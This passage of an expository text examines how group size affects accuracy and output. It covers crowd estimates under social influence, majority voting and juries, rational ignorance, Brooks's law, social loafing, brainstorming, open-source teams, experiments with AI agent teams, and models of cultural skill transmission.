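Lorenz and colleagues also tested what happens when people learn what others think. Students in groups of twelve answered each of six questions five times. Between rounds, they saw no information about others' answers on two of the questions, the group's average on another two, and everyone's estimates on the remaining two. They earned money for answers close to the truth but not for agreeing with each other.

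When the students saw others' estimates, their own moved much closer together, but the group's error did not fall significantly. With the twelve estimates in order, the truth would ideally lie in the middle, between the sixth and the seventh. After the students saw others' estimates, it lay about one place nearer the edge, yet they became more confident. A government that consulted such a group could easily take its close agreement and confidence as signs of accuracy.

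Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola reached a more favourable result in 2017. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes their experiment, in which 1,360 people estimated quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar. Some worked in 13 networks of 40 people who all had the same number of contacts. Others worked in 13 networks of 40 in which one person had far more contacts than the rest. After a first estimate, people in both kinds of network saw the average of their contacts' estimates and revised their own, twice. The remaining 320 people answered three times without seeing anyone else's estimates.

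In the equal networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43% and the average individual error by 23%. The error of the group's median fell by 12% and that of its mean by 10%. In the networks with a central person, the group improved when that person's first estimate was on the same side of the group's estimate as the truth, and got worse when it was on the opposite side.

A group's mean can improve in this way if the more accurate members change their minds less. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 100, 130 and 160, with a mean of 130. Each sees the average of the other two. If all three move halfway towards it, their guesses become 122.5, 130 and 137.5, and the mean is still 130. If the first person instead moves only a tenth of the way, to 104.5, the mean falls to 124. In the experiment, people with larger initial errors revised their guesses more, even after Becker allowed for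 how far those guesses were from their contacts' average. Groups in which this tendency was stronger improved more.

Becker measured errors in standard deviations of the first estimates. The mean's error fell modestly, from 0.69 to 0.62, but adding people would have reduced it less. Chance alone would give the mean of 40 independent guesses an error of about 0.16 (1/√40), so most of the 0.69 was error that people had in common. With an unlimited number of similar people answering alone, the mean's error would still have been about 0.67.

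The two experiments' results conflict less than their conclusions. By Page's identity, a crowd's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus the diversity of their estimates. If diversity fell in Zurich while the group's error stayed about the same, the average individual error must have fallen too, and Becker notes that a reanalysis of the data confirmed this. So in both experiments, seeing others' estimates made the typical person more accurate. The disagreement is about whether the group's average also became more accurate. Lorenz and colleagues mention that its error fell slightly, and Becker argues that their experiment was too small to detect the improvement reliably.

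Differences in the questions also matter. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. Equal influence worked better when first estimates followed a bell curve, and unequal influence worked better when a few guesses were extremely high. Suppose the truth is 100, nine people guess 100 and one guesses 10,000. The mean is 1,090. If a random member has a third of the influence and the group's mean has the rest, the estimate has a 90% chance of falling to 760. But the median of the original guesses is already 100, with no discussion needed.

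The order in which people answer can also make influence unequal. In one version of Simoiu's experiment, people saw the most popular answers so far, or the median so far, before giving their own. The crowd's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 72% to 67%. When the first three answers were poor, the crowd did not recover. On numerical questions, the crowd's rank among individuals fell from the 66th percentile to the 63rd, although its average relative error also fell slightly, from 22% to 19%. Showing people only the three latest answers, or three confident ones, did not significantly change the crowd's rank.

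### Where extra members stop mattering

The equivalent number of independent judges reaches 90% of its ceiling when the group has about 9(1 − ρ)/ρ members, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. That means 3 forecasters for US growth and 6 for inflation, but 36 judges if ρ is 0.2 and 171 if it is 0.05. A committee of economists who use the same data can therefore be very small, while a website that attracts people with different sources of information has reason to keep recruiting.

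Extra members become useful again if their errors differ from those of the existing members, even if they are somewhat less accurate. Suppose two experts each have a typical error of 10 and their errors correlate at 0.8. The typical error of their average is 9.5. Replacing one of them with an outsider whose typical error is 12, but whose errors are independent of the remaining expert's, reduces it to 7.8. Hogarth found that experts who lower the average correlation can add more than those with the highest individual validity.

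People can also lose this independence without meeting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out that many forecasters may now privately consult the same AI system, which can give them all the same error.

A group that learns how its past forecasts turned out can also correct part of its bias. In *A many-designs study of 516 algorithms*, König-Kersting, Litovsky and colleagues (2026) had 129 research teams propose ways of combining forecasts from 1,182 people. The main predictor of greater accuracy was the use of past outcomes, usually to measure earlier errors or train a model. This helped in politics and climate, but the study found no such benefit in economics or sport.

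## Do members of larger groups know less?

An outsider whose errors are independent of the existing members' errors can improve a group even if the outsider is somewhat less accurate than they are. How much less accurate the outsider can be depends on the group's size. Members of a very large group may also have less reason to inform themselves.

### Trading quality for quantity

An expert who is right 80% of the time is more accurate than the majority vote of three independent judges who are each right 70% of the time, which is right 78.4% of the time. With five of these judges, the majority is right 83.7% of the time and beats the expert. The table shows how accurate independent judges must be for their majority to match the expert.

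| Judges | Accuracy each one needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.67 |
| 11 | 0.62 |
| 101 | 0.54 |

A person's edge is the amount by which their accuracy exceeds one half. The accuracy of a majority depends roughly on its members' average edge multiplied by √N, where N is the size of the group. A group a hundred times as large as another can therefore be about as accurate if its members have a tenth of the edge. If the average edge shrinks faster than 1/√N as the group grows, the larger group's majority is less accurate.

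In *Optimum committee size*, Karotkin and Paroush give criteria and an algorithm for finding the best team size when competence falls as the team grows. Using them requires knowing how fast competence falls, which can be expensive to measure.

### When each recruit is weaker than the last

Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, model an organiser who recruits the ablest people first. The best member is right 80% of the time, and each later member has 2% less edge than the one before:

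accuracy of member m = 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.98^(m − 1)

The sixtieth member is right 59% of the time and the hundredth 54%. If their errors are independent, majority votes give these results:

| Members | Chance of a correct majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 11 | 0.98 |
| 61 | 0.998 |
| 101 | 0.997 |
| 1,001 | 0.83 |
| 10,001 | 0.62 |

Accuracy peaks at 61 members. Everyone in the largest group is more accurate than chance, but most only slightly, so their votes add almost nothing but noise.

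The model also implies a rule for when to stop recruiting. A majority's accuracy depends on the members' total edge over chance divided by √N, where N is the number of members. Adding one person to a group of 100 raises √N by about 0.5%, so the newcomer must raise the total edge by at least as much to keep accuracy from falling. To do that, the newcomer needs at least half the average member's edge. If members are right 70% of the time on average, a newcomer must be right at least 60% of the time.

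Adding less accurate members can make a group's decisions worse because everyone gets an equal vote. If the group knew each member's accuracy, it could give less weight to the weaker members' votes, and adding people would then never make its decisions worse.

### Do selected crowds beat whole crowds?

Goldstein and colleagues tested selection in fantasy soccer, a game in which people pick teams of real English Premier League players and score points when those players do well. Each week, participants name one player captain, and that player's points count double. The researchers ranked 61,635 participants by their records in earlier seasons, then followed their captain choices through the 2012/13 season.

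Copying a random participant's captains would have earned 212 points on average. Picking the most popular captain each week would have earned about 280, whether the choice was based on the whole crowd or on 30 or more random participants. Using top-ranked participants instead of random ones raised the total to over 300 for every group size up to 10,000. Giving higher-ranked participants more weight improved the result only slightly.

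A group of 10,000 is still large, so the advantage came from leaving out the weaker five sixths of the crowd. The advantage was also only about 20 points over 38 weekly choices in a single season, and a few lucky choices of captain could account for much of it.

*The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) compared selected crowds with whole ones on 40 sets of laboratory questions and on forecasts of six US economic indicators. The table shows how much smaller each method's error was than the average individual's. The figures for selected crowds are averages over crowd sizes from two to ten.

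| Whose answers | Laboratory questions | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Best person in the last round | 12% | 15% |
| Best person over earlier rounds | 25% | 10% |
| Everyone | 37% | 21% |
| Top 2 to 10 in the last round | 34% | 26% |
| Top 2 to 10 over earlier rounds | 42% | 24% |

Selected crowds easily beat the person with the best record. Their advantage over the whole crowd was small, and was statistically significant only for economic forecasts when members were selected by their results in the last round. But the average forecast of just three economists, chosen by their latest results, was more accurate than the whole panel's, so selection can at least make it unnecessary to consult everyone.

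### Finding the skilled in advance

Past success is partly luck. Sung Won Sohn made the most accurate forecasts for the second half of 2005 among about 50 economists whom the *Wall Street Journal* surveyed. His forecasts for the next six months ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation.

In fantasy soccer, experience and past rank together explained 23% of the variation in the next season's scores, a correlation of 0.48 between predicted and actual scores. Choosing people by these predictions is therefore like choosing ideas by imperfect ratings. The predicted scores of the top sixth are about 1.5 standard deviations above average, but their actual scores in the new season should be only about 0.7 standard deviations above average.

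People also tend to trust too few experts. Mannes and colleagues had 80 students choose which of 11 economists' interest-rate forecasts to use over 24 rounds. Half the students had to pick either one economist or the average of all 11, and they picked one economist 80% of the time. The other half could average any subset and did slightly better. Only 16 of the 80 did better than they would have by averaging all 11 every time.

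Selection works better with longer records. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) describes how one team won forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. The team put each year's top performers into elite groups, and these forecasters stayed accurate for two years across hundreds of questions. Some of that accuracy may have come from working with other good forecasters.

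*Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* measures each person's contribution relative to the group instead of ranking people by their own accuracy. In forecasts of almost 200 events by 1,233 people, giving weight to those with positive contributions worked better than an equal average or weights based on individual accuracy.

### Why voters may not bother to learn

In 1957 the economist Anthony Downs argued that most people in a large electorate have little reason to study politics, because one vote is so unlikely to change the result. Economists call this rational ignorance.

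A vote decides a two-way election only if everyone else splits evenly. If the others vote at random, the chance of an even split is 8% among 101 voters and 0.08% among a million. Suppose the better candidate is worth $1,000 to a voter, and a week of reading would raise the voter's chance of recognising that candidate by 10 percentage points. The reading is worth $100 to someone who decides alone, $8 to one of 101 voters and 8 cents to one of a million.

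*Costly information acquisition. Better to toss a coin* (2014) describes the optimistic reply that uninformed votes are roughly random and cancel out. If 990,000 people vote at random and 10,000 know the right answer, the informed voters almost always decide the election. But if 51% of the uninformed vote for the wrong candidate, that candidate wins by about 9,800 votes.

In *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?*, Martinelli (2003) models an election in which each voter chooses how much to learn. A voter can be right with probability 0.5 + x at a cost of C(x). Voters stop learning when a little more accuracy would cost more than its expected benefit, which depends on the chance that their vote decides the election. As the electorate grows, this chance shrinks and x falls towards zero.

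The election can still go well, because the majority's accuracy depends on x × √N. In a nearly even race, the chance that one vote decides falls in proportion to 1/√N. The outcome then depends on how the cost of learning rises:

- **If C(x) = x³**, the first bits of information are so cheap that x falls more slowly than 1/√N. The chance of choosing the right candidate approaches 1.
- **If C(x) = x²**, x falls exactly as fast as 1/√N, and the chance settles at a constant.
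- **If C(x) = x^1.5**, x falls faster than 1/√N, and a large electorate does no better than a coin toss.

If choosing the right candidate is worth 1 in the same units as the cost, the first two cases give these results:

| Voters | Each voter right (x³) | Election right (x³) | Each voter right (x²) | Election right (x²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 0.582 | 0.953 | 0.532 | 0.742 |
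| 1,001 | 0.532 | 0.980 | 0.510 | 0.742 |
| Very large | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.741 |

A person deciding alone would learn everything and always be right, so going from one voter to three makes the decision worse in both cases. When the cost is x³, accuracy then recovers as the electorate grows, and each voter makes much less effort.

If accuracy costs at least 0.01 per unit from the start, nobody learns anything once the chance of deciding the outcome falls below 1%, which happens at about 6,400 voters. Partisans who always support the same side also make the result worse. If they make up half of all voters and are split evenly between the sides, the 74% in the x² case falls to about 65%.

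Martinelli thinks it realistic that a voter's first bit of information takes little effort to get, because people come across political news in daily life and only have to give it a little attention. If some information takes no effort, each voter's judgment stays better than chance by a fixed margin however many people vote, and a large electorate is almost always right, provided that voters' errors are independent.

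The model also predicts that large elections will almost always be very close, since voters who know next to nothing split almost evenly. Many national elections are not close, probably because voters have shared biases, loyalties or information they got without effort, all of which the model leaves out.

### Strategic voting in juries

Jurors may also vote against their own evidence. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models a jury that convicts only if everyone votes guilty. Each juror privately receives one piece of evidence, which points to guilt or innocence and is correct with probability p.

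When a jury must be unanimous to convict, a juror's vote matters only if all the others vote guilty, which suggests that their evidence points to guilt. A juror who reasons this way may vote guilty even when their own evidence points to innocence. But the others may be reasoning the same way, which makes their votes less informative.

In equilibrium, the other jurors' guilty votes exactly balance the juror's own evidence. Let a be the chance that a juror votes guilty when the defendant is guilty, and b the chance when the defendant is innocent. If half of all defendants are guilty and jurors want to convict whenever guilt is more likely than innocence, then:

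(a / b)^(N − 1) = p / (1 − p)

The right-hand side does not change with N, so as the jury grows, a/b must move closer to 1. Each vote then carries less information. With p = 0.7, the model gives:

| Jurors | Vote guilty despite evidence of innocence | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 14% | 50% |
| 6 | 65% | 19% | 48% |
| 12 | 82% | 21% | 48% |
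| Very large | almost 100% | 23% | 47% |

The average of the two error rates rises from 32% with three jurors to 34% with twelve, while one juror deciding alone would be wrong 30% of the time. If 13 jurors each followed their own evidence and decided by simple majority, they would be wrong only 6% of the time. The higher error rate therefore comes from combining a large jury with the unanimity rule.

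The figures also depend on the standard of proof. If jurors want to convict only when they are at least 90% sure, a jury of twelve convicts 0.5% of innocent defendants but acquits 86% of guilty ones.

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested this reasoning with groups of three and six, under majority and unanimity rules, with and without discussion before the vote. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own evidence pointed to innocence, roughly as the model predicts. This shows that people vote strategically, but that alone does not establish that larger real juries make more mistakes.

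Real jurors talk before they vote, and a split jury usually leads to a mistrial instead of an acquittal. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds each of these features to the model and finds general conditions under which jurors have no reason to vote against their evidence. Under those conditions, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other voting rule. If jurors share their evidence honestly, they don't have to infer what the others know from their votes.

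### Electorates, panels and open crowds

Rational ignorance matters most in national elections. On a panel of nine, each member's vote decides the outcome 27% of the time if the other eight vote at random, so each has a good reason to prepare. Panel members may also care about their reputations or want the organisation to invite them back.

An employer can strengthen this incentive by paying for correct decisions. Teshima (2024) models a committee whose members must pay to become informed and have no reason to decide well except the employer's payment. If the employer has no initial preference between the options, the best committee size rises and then falls as the quality of information improves. This makes sense because poor information is not worth buying many times, and when information is very good, a few informed members are enough.

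A panel that starts with the best available experts is at greater risk of adding weak members as it grows than a jury, whose members a court draws at random.

In an open crowd, size does not weaken the incentive to learn if participants earn points for their own accuracy. But newcomers may be less skilled. In fantasy soccer, people who had played in one of the previous three seasons scored 30 to 35 points more than those who had played in none, a difference of only about 2% of a typical season's total. An organiser who keeps records can let everyone in and later count only the answers of those who do well. A larger crowd then provides more good forecasters to choose from, even if most people who join add nothing.

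## Do the costs of working together outgrow the gains?

Forecasters who answer separately take up none of each other's time. People who work together have to explain things, wait for each other and agree on who does what, and they may try less hard than they would alone. If a team doubles in size and output per person falls by more than half, its total output falls. If output per person falls by only a third, the total rises by a third, although the same people might have produced even more working separately.

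### Possible links and actual ones

In a team of N people, each person has N − 1 colleagues. Multiplying N by N − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs who could talk to each other is:

N(N − 1) / 2

Doubling a team from 50 to 100 people therefore raises the number of possible links about fourfold, from 1,225 to 4,950. This alone does not prove that large teams fail. As Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) point out in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, the formula counts possible relationships, not actual communication. What matters to each person is how many colleagues they deal with. Suppose each contact takes up 1% of a person's working time, and one unit of output is what a person could do alone:

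| Team size | Possible links | Output if everyone talks to everyone | Output if each person talks to at most five others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 45 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 25.5 | 47.5 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 1.0 | 95.0 |

If everyone on a team talks to everyone else, output peaks at about 50 people, and a team of 100 has almost no time left for work. Output keeps growing with the team if contacts stay limited.

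Some large teams are closer to the second case. In *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022), Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues studied 201 projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share and develop code. The number of colleagues whose code each developer edited rose with team size up to about 50 people, then hardly changed.

An organisation can also limit links deliberately. If 100 people form ten teams of ten, and only the ten leaders talk across teams, there are 495 links instead of 4,950. But people in different teams can then reach each other only through their leaders.

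### Adding people to a late project

The computer scientist Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". Newcomers have to learn the project, and teaching them takes time from the people who would otherwise be finishing it. Someone also has to divide the work again, and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with.

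Suppose five programmers have 15 person-months of work left, which will take them three months, and their manager adds five more people. For a month the original five teach the newcomers, and nobody makes any progress. All ten then work, but coordination takes 30% of their time, so they complete seven person-months of work each month and finish after 3.1 months. If 30 person-months had been left, adding five people would have cut the time from six months to 5.3. In this example, adding people saves time only if the original team would have needed more than three and a half months.

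Brooks's law is mainly about when people join a project. A team that starts with ten people trains them and divides the work once, early on, when there is plenty of time to make up the hours spent.

Brooks recommended organising programmers like a surgical team, in which one person does the critical work and specialists support them. Wu and colleagues organised AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by themselves) similarly. The agents produced software of competitive quality at a similar cost to other arrangements, but took longer.

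### Lost effort and lost coordination

In 1913, the French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann published the best-known early measurements of how groups lose output. Psychologists relied for decades on a German account from 1927, until *Ringelmann rediscovered* (Kravitz and Martin, 1986) described the original article. By Ringelmann's figures, output per worker fell by about seven percentage points with each added person, to 56% of solo performance in a group of seven and 49% in a group of eight. Both groups did the work of 3.9 people working alone, so the eighth person added nothing.

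Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann Effect*, repeated the rope-pulling with groups of one to six and found a different pattern. The average pull per person fell significantly as groups grew to two and then three, but fell little further with a fourth, fifth or sixth person. If the loss levels off like this, each extra person still adds to the total pull.

A group may pull badly because its members pull at different moments or because each tries less hard. To separate these causes, Ingham's second study had people pull alone while believing that others were pulling with them. They pulled significantly less hard than those who knew they were alone, according to FORRT's *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*, an open textbook chapter. Poor timing cannot explain this loss, because nobody else was pulling. Psychologists call such a loss of effort social loafing.

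The two losses need different remedies. A coach who calls out the rhythm can improve timing, but that does little to motivate someone who thinks their effort will make no difference.

### Taking turns to speak

The advertising executive Alex Osborn popularised brainstorming in the 1950s, believing that people think of more ideas in a group. But in studies by Girotra and Rietzschel, students produced fewer than half as many ideas when they worked together as when they worked apart. Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe had investigated three possible causes of this gap in 1987: people in groups might make less effort, fear criticism or lose ideas because only one person can speak at a time.

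Assessing people's contributions individually helped somewhat, but far too little to explain the gap. Diehl and Stroebe then put people in separate rooms, with lights that showed when another member of their group was speaking. Those who had to wait for the others to finish produced far fewer ideas than those who could speak whenever they liked. This happened even when they could not hear the others, so the waiting itself caused most of the loss.

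Four people working alone for 15 minutes have an hour of speaking time between them, while a group that takes turns has only 15 minutes, whatever its size. But lack of speaking time is only part of the problem, since Girotra's groups averaged one idea every two and a half minutes, which left plenty of time to say more. People waiting to speak must also remember their ideas while listening to someone else, which makes it harder to think of new ones.

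If turn-taking causes the loss, people who write at the same time should avoid that loss. In an experiment that Paul Paulus and Huei-Chuan Yang published in 2000, groups of four who passed ideas around on slips of paper produced more ideas than four people writing alone. Computers also let everyone write at once and read the others' ideas when they choose. Alan Dennis and Joseph Valacich reported in 1993 that groups of twelve at computers produced more distinct ideas than twelve people working separately, though groups of six had no such advantage. A larger group gives its members more ideas to build on, and seeing those ideas stops people from repeating them.

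Written exchange therefore removes the loss and, in large groups, can turn it into a gain, at least in the number of ideas.

### Larger teams on a complex task

In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, Andrew Mao, Winter Mason, Siddharth Suri and Duncan Watts measured effort and output in the same teams. They gave 47 teams of 1 to 32 online workers an hour to find reports of damage in 1,567 Twitter messages about a typhoon in the Philippines. The workers could chat, edit a shared list of events and place them on a map, but nobody told them how to organise themselves.

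People in the largest teams put in about 30% less effort on average than people working alone, although their pay depended partly on how long each person was active. They also chose easier work, spending about half as much time classifying events and about 50% more time discarding irrelevant messages. Many complained that their team was too big, but larger teams scored higher overall.

The score, called F1, combines the share of a team's reports that are correct with the share of real events it finds. Here the researchers counted 49 real events, so:

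F1 = 2 × correct reports / (all reports + 49)

A team with 20 correct reports out of 30 scores 0.51. A team with 30 correct out of 80 finds more real events but scores only 0.47, because most of its reports are wrong.

To test whether teamwork itself helped, Mao and colleagues pooled the reports of people who had worked alone. These artificial teams outscored real ones of the same size when both were small, but the artificial teams' score peaked at about eight person-hours and then declined. Among teams of 16 or more, real ones averaged 0.535 and artificial ones 0.348.

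The artificial teams still found more of the real events, but they did worse overall because nobody removed the errors from their pooled lists. Members of the real teams could see and correct each other's reports. Collaboration therefore helped people choose which reports to keep more than it helped them find events, and an editor who cleaned up the pooled lists might have removed much of the real teams' advantage. The comparison also included only four teams of 16 and four of 32.

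Nada Hashmi's MIT thesis, *The More the Merrier?* (2018), also favours fairly large online groups. It reports that groups of 20 consistently outperformed groups of 4 on a test of collective intelligence, under different degrees of time pressure. With sizes from 5 to 40, performance rose and then fell, peaking at about 25 people, or about 30 when the groups had a special collaboration tool. Hashmi, Shankaranarayanan and Malone (2023) returned to online group size in the article *Is bigger better?*

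The decline above 30 people suggests that the costs of working together can outgrow the gains even online. But a group of 20 has five times as many people as a group of 4, so its better score does not show that 20 people should work as one group rather than as five groups of 4.

### When two people do no better than one

*The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration* (Straub, Tsvetkova and Yasseri, 2023) reports losses even in teams of two. Participants classified wildlife photographs from Mozambique's Gorongosa National Park. They first trained alone for 30 minutes, either on a wide range of animals or on similar-looking antelope species. They then classified antelope photographs for 45 minutes, alone or in pairs that had to agree on each answer.

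Individuals were faster than pairs, whatever the pair's combination of training. On easy questions, such as how many animals were in the picture, pairs were no more accurate than individuals. On the hardest question, the species, people with specialist training who worked alone improved their accuracy by 41% over their own early performance, while those who worked with another specialist improved by only 24%.

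Pairing helped people without specialist training. On the species question, pairs with one specialist improved in accuracy by 37% more than non-specialists working alone. The specialist supplied knowledge the other person lacked, while two people with the same training had less to teach each other.

The comparison makes pairs look more efficient than they were, because two people working separately could have classified two sets of pictures in the same time. However, the pairs had only 45 minutes, which gave them little time to develop a routine, and Straub and colleagues did not test larger groups.

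### The dispute over open-source software

Open-source projects record every change to their code and let anyone contribute, so they should be a good place to measure the effect of team size. But researchers studying them have reached opposite conclusions.

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014) reported in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?* that output grows faster than the number of developers. In 164 projects, the number of commits (saved sets of changes) in a five-day period rose on average with the number of active developers to the power of 4/3. At that rate, doubling the developers multiplies commits by about 2.5 and raises output per person by about 26%. But Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer found that output per developer fell as teams grew.

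Maillart and Sornette (2016) replied in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* that the two teams had studied projects of different sizes. All of Scholtes's projects had more than 50 developers, while 134 of the 164 in their own study had fewer. The faster-than-proportional growth disappeared once more than 30 to 50 people were active at the same time. If they are right, both findings could be correct for the projects each team studied.

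But the growth in small projects does not necessarily mean that people made each other more productive. A few developers write most of the code, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. More people may also contribute, and each may do more, during busy periods such as when a new version is due.

Gote and colleagues, including all three members of Scholtes's team, later sampled projects evenly across team sizes from 2 to 1,711 developers. Doubling the team lowered output per person by 22% to 30% when they held constant how many colleagues each developer worked with and how much of others' code they edited. Without that adjustment, their coefficients imply a fall of 13% to 21%. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) reports that the negative relationship held when researchers repeated the analysis with four different software tools.

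The fall in output per person is more convincing than the claimed increase, but it does not mean that large projects produce less. If output per person falls by 30% when a team doubles in size, the team still produces 40% more in total. The fall is also not a direct test of Brooks's law, the claim that adding people to a late project delays it further. Part of the fall may be unrelated to coordination, because popular projects attract many people who contribute only once or twice.

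Team size alone explained at most 11% of the variation in output per person in the main regressions. Adding the two measures of how developers worked together raised this to between a third and a half. Developers tended to produce less in teams where a larger share of edits were to other people's code. Output may therefore depend less on how many people join than on whether they can work on separate parts of the program.

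### AI agents on a fixed budget

Researchers can repeat a task with many more AI agents than people. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of using 100 agents for 12 hours each. The members of a team shared a forum, and a program scored every attempt, so finding the best result needed no judgement. Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where both were tried. On all four, a single team of 100 also scored lower than a single team of 64. Agents tended to copy a teammate's best solution, which helped small teams but left large ones with too few approaches. However, there were only one to five runs for each larger team size. The forum's index also left out some posts in teams of 64 and 100, so some of the loss may come from the forum's design.

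Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single AI agents with small teams on six kinds of task. Teams with a coordinator did 81% better than single agents at financial research, where one agent could study company filings while another read the news. All types of team did worse at planning in the game Minecraft, by 39% to 70%, because each step depended on the one before. One agent would look up a recipe and another would check the materials, when a single agent could do both and make the object. The budgets were not strictly equal. Teams and single agents had the same limit on total steps, but the teams processed more text, and they still did worse at planning.

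### Which tasks reward a larger team

The most useful thing to know about a task is how much of it people can do at the same time. Let s be the share of the work that must happen in sequence, and let each team member add a coordination cost of c. If one person working without these costs would take 1 unit of time, a team of N takes:

time = s + (1 − s) / N + cN

The best team size is √((1 − s) / c), where s is the share of the work that must happen in sequence and c is the coordination time each member adds, as a share of the time one person would need for the whole job. If s is 20% and c is 0.2%, the best size is 20 people, who finish in 28% of the time one person would need. A team of 100 takes 41% of that time. If s is 60% and c stays the same, the best size is 14, and that team takes 66% of the time one person would need.

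The coordination cost c depends on the task as well as the team's organisation. It is low when people can work in parallel and combine their results in a shared list, as the crisis mappers did. It is high when every decision needs everyone's agreement, or when only one person can speak at a time. Adding a newcomer also takes more time when the work is slow to learn, which matters most when little work remains.

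The formula leaves out how people improve each other's work. These gains are largest when members know different things or can spot each other's mistakes, and smallest when one person can already do the job well. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. This happens because a team that starts close to the best possible result has little to gain from more members but still has to coordinate them. The same reasoning applies to teams in general, though the 45% figure is specific to the agents and tests in those experiments.

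## Do larger populations recognise and keep good ideas?

The members of a team work on a problem at the same time, but a society also has to pass its solutions on to people who were not there when someone found them. If learners copy well and sometimes improve on what they copy, skills and tools get better over generations, which anthropologists call cumulative cultural evolution. Kremer's equation for technology leaves out the danger that skills decay when learners copy badly, because in it ideas are never lost.

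### Copying with errors

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) modelled a population in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person, such as the best net-maker. Most learners end up worse than this expert, because they cannot see every detail of the technique and forget some of what they do see. A few end up better, through a lucky mistake or an experiment that works. The next generation then copies the best of them.

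In the model, α is how far the most common result falls short of the expert's skill, and β is how widely learners' results vary. The results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good ones. Among N learners, the best result is on average β × (0.577 + ln N) above the most common one. From one generation to the next, the expert's skill therefore changes by:

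change in skill = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

The average person's skill changes by the same amount. Skill grows only if N is above a threshold:

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

Suppose β is 1, and α is 8 for a hard skill, such as making bone-tipped arrows, and 6 for an easier one. Each learner of the hard skill has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of surpassing the expert. The chance that at least one of them does so is 74% among 4,000 learners and 28% among 1,000. The average changes in skill per generation, in units of β, are:

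| Learners | Hard skill | Easier skill |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.82 | −0.82 |
| 1,000 | −0.52 | +1.48 |
| 4,000 | +0.87 | +2.87 |
| 10,000 | +1.79 | +3.79 |

The hard skill declines if there are fewer than about 1,670 learners, and the easier one if there are fewer than about 230. If the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000, the hard skill starts to decline, while the easier one keeps improving, but more slowly. Somebody may later reinvent a lost skill, but their pupils will copy it imperfectly and it will fade again.

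Each tenfold increase in population adds the same 2.3 units, so a large population gains little from a few more people. Each extra unit of difficulty (α) multiplies the threshold population by 2.7. More variation among learners (β) lowers the threshold, because a wider spread produces more exceptional results and nobody copies the bad ones. If β were 1.2 instead of 1, the hard skill would need only about 440 people.

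Many people learn mainly from their parents. If only a share p of learning comes from the expert and the rest from parents, the change in skill per generation shrinks to p times its former size. The threshold stays the same as long as people learn something from the expert.

### Whom do people copy?

Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, tested how much such results depend on their assumptions. Replacing Henrich's Gumbel distribution with an ordinary bell curve weakened the effect of population size but did not remove it. If both curves have the same standard deviation, a fall in population from 4,000 to 1,000 reduces the best person's lead over the average by 1.4 units with the Gumbel distribution and by about 0.5 with the bell curve.

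The assumption that people copy the best matters more. Vaesen tested it in a related model that Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas published in 2009, in which people learn from a parent and then may learn from someone more skilled. When learners picked the second teacher at random, population size made almost no difference, except in very small populations. It made no difference at all when they preferred teachers of typical skill. Even when they favoured the most skilled, a population of 1,000 could sustain little more skill than a population of 250.

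A rough calculation shows how much choosing the right teacher matters. Suppose that skill follows a bell curve and that learners end up, on average, three standard deviations below whoever they copy. If they always copy the most skilled person, a population of about 450 can maintain the skill. If they instead copy whoever seems best, and apparent skill correlates with real skill at 0.8, the population needs about 6,500 people. This is because, as with choosing among ideas, the person they pick is only 0.8 times as far above average as the best person. With a correlation of 0.5, the population needs hundreds of millions of people.

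Good teachers are harder to pick out when a tool has many parts that affect one another. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) simulated tools with up to 50 parts. Learners were more likely to copy better tools, but sometimes made errors. After 100 generations, populations of 500 had better tools than populations of 10 if the parts were largely independent. When each of 50 parts depended on at least 30 others, the advantage disappeared on some measures, and even populations of 10,000 did no better than populations of 10.

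One reason was that the best tools barely stood out, so learners often copied mediocre ones. Errors also did more damage, because a change to one part alters the value of many others. With a 1% chance of error in each of 50 parts, about 40% of copies contain at least one error. When every learner could identify the single best tool, large populations kept their advantage unless errors were frequent.

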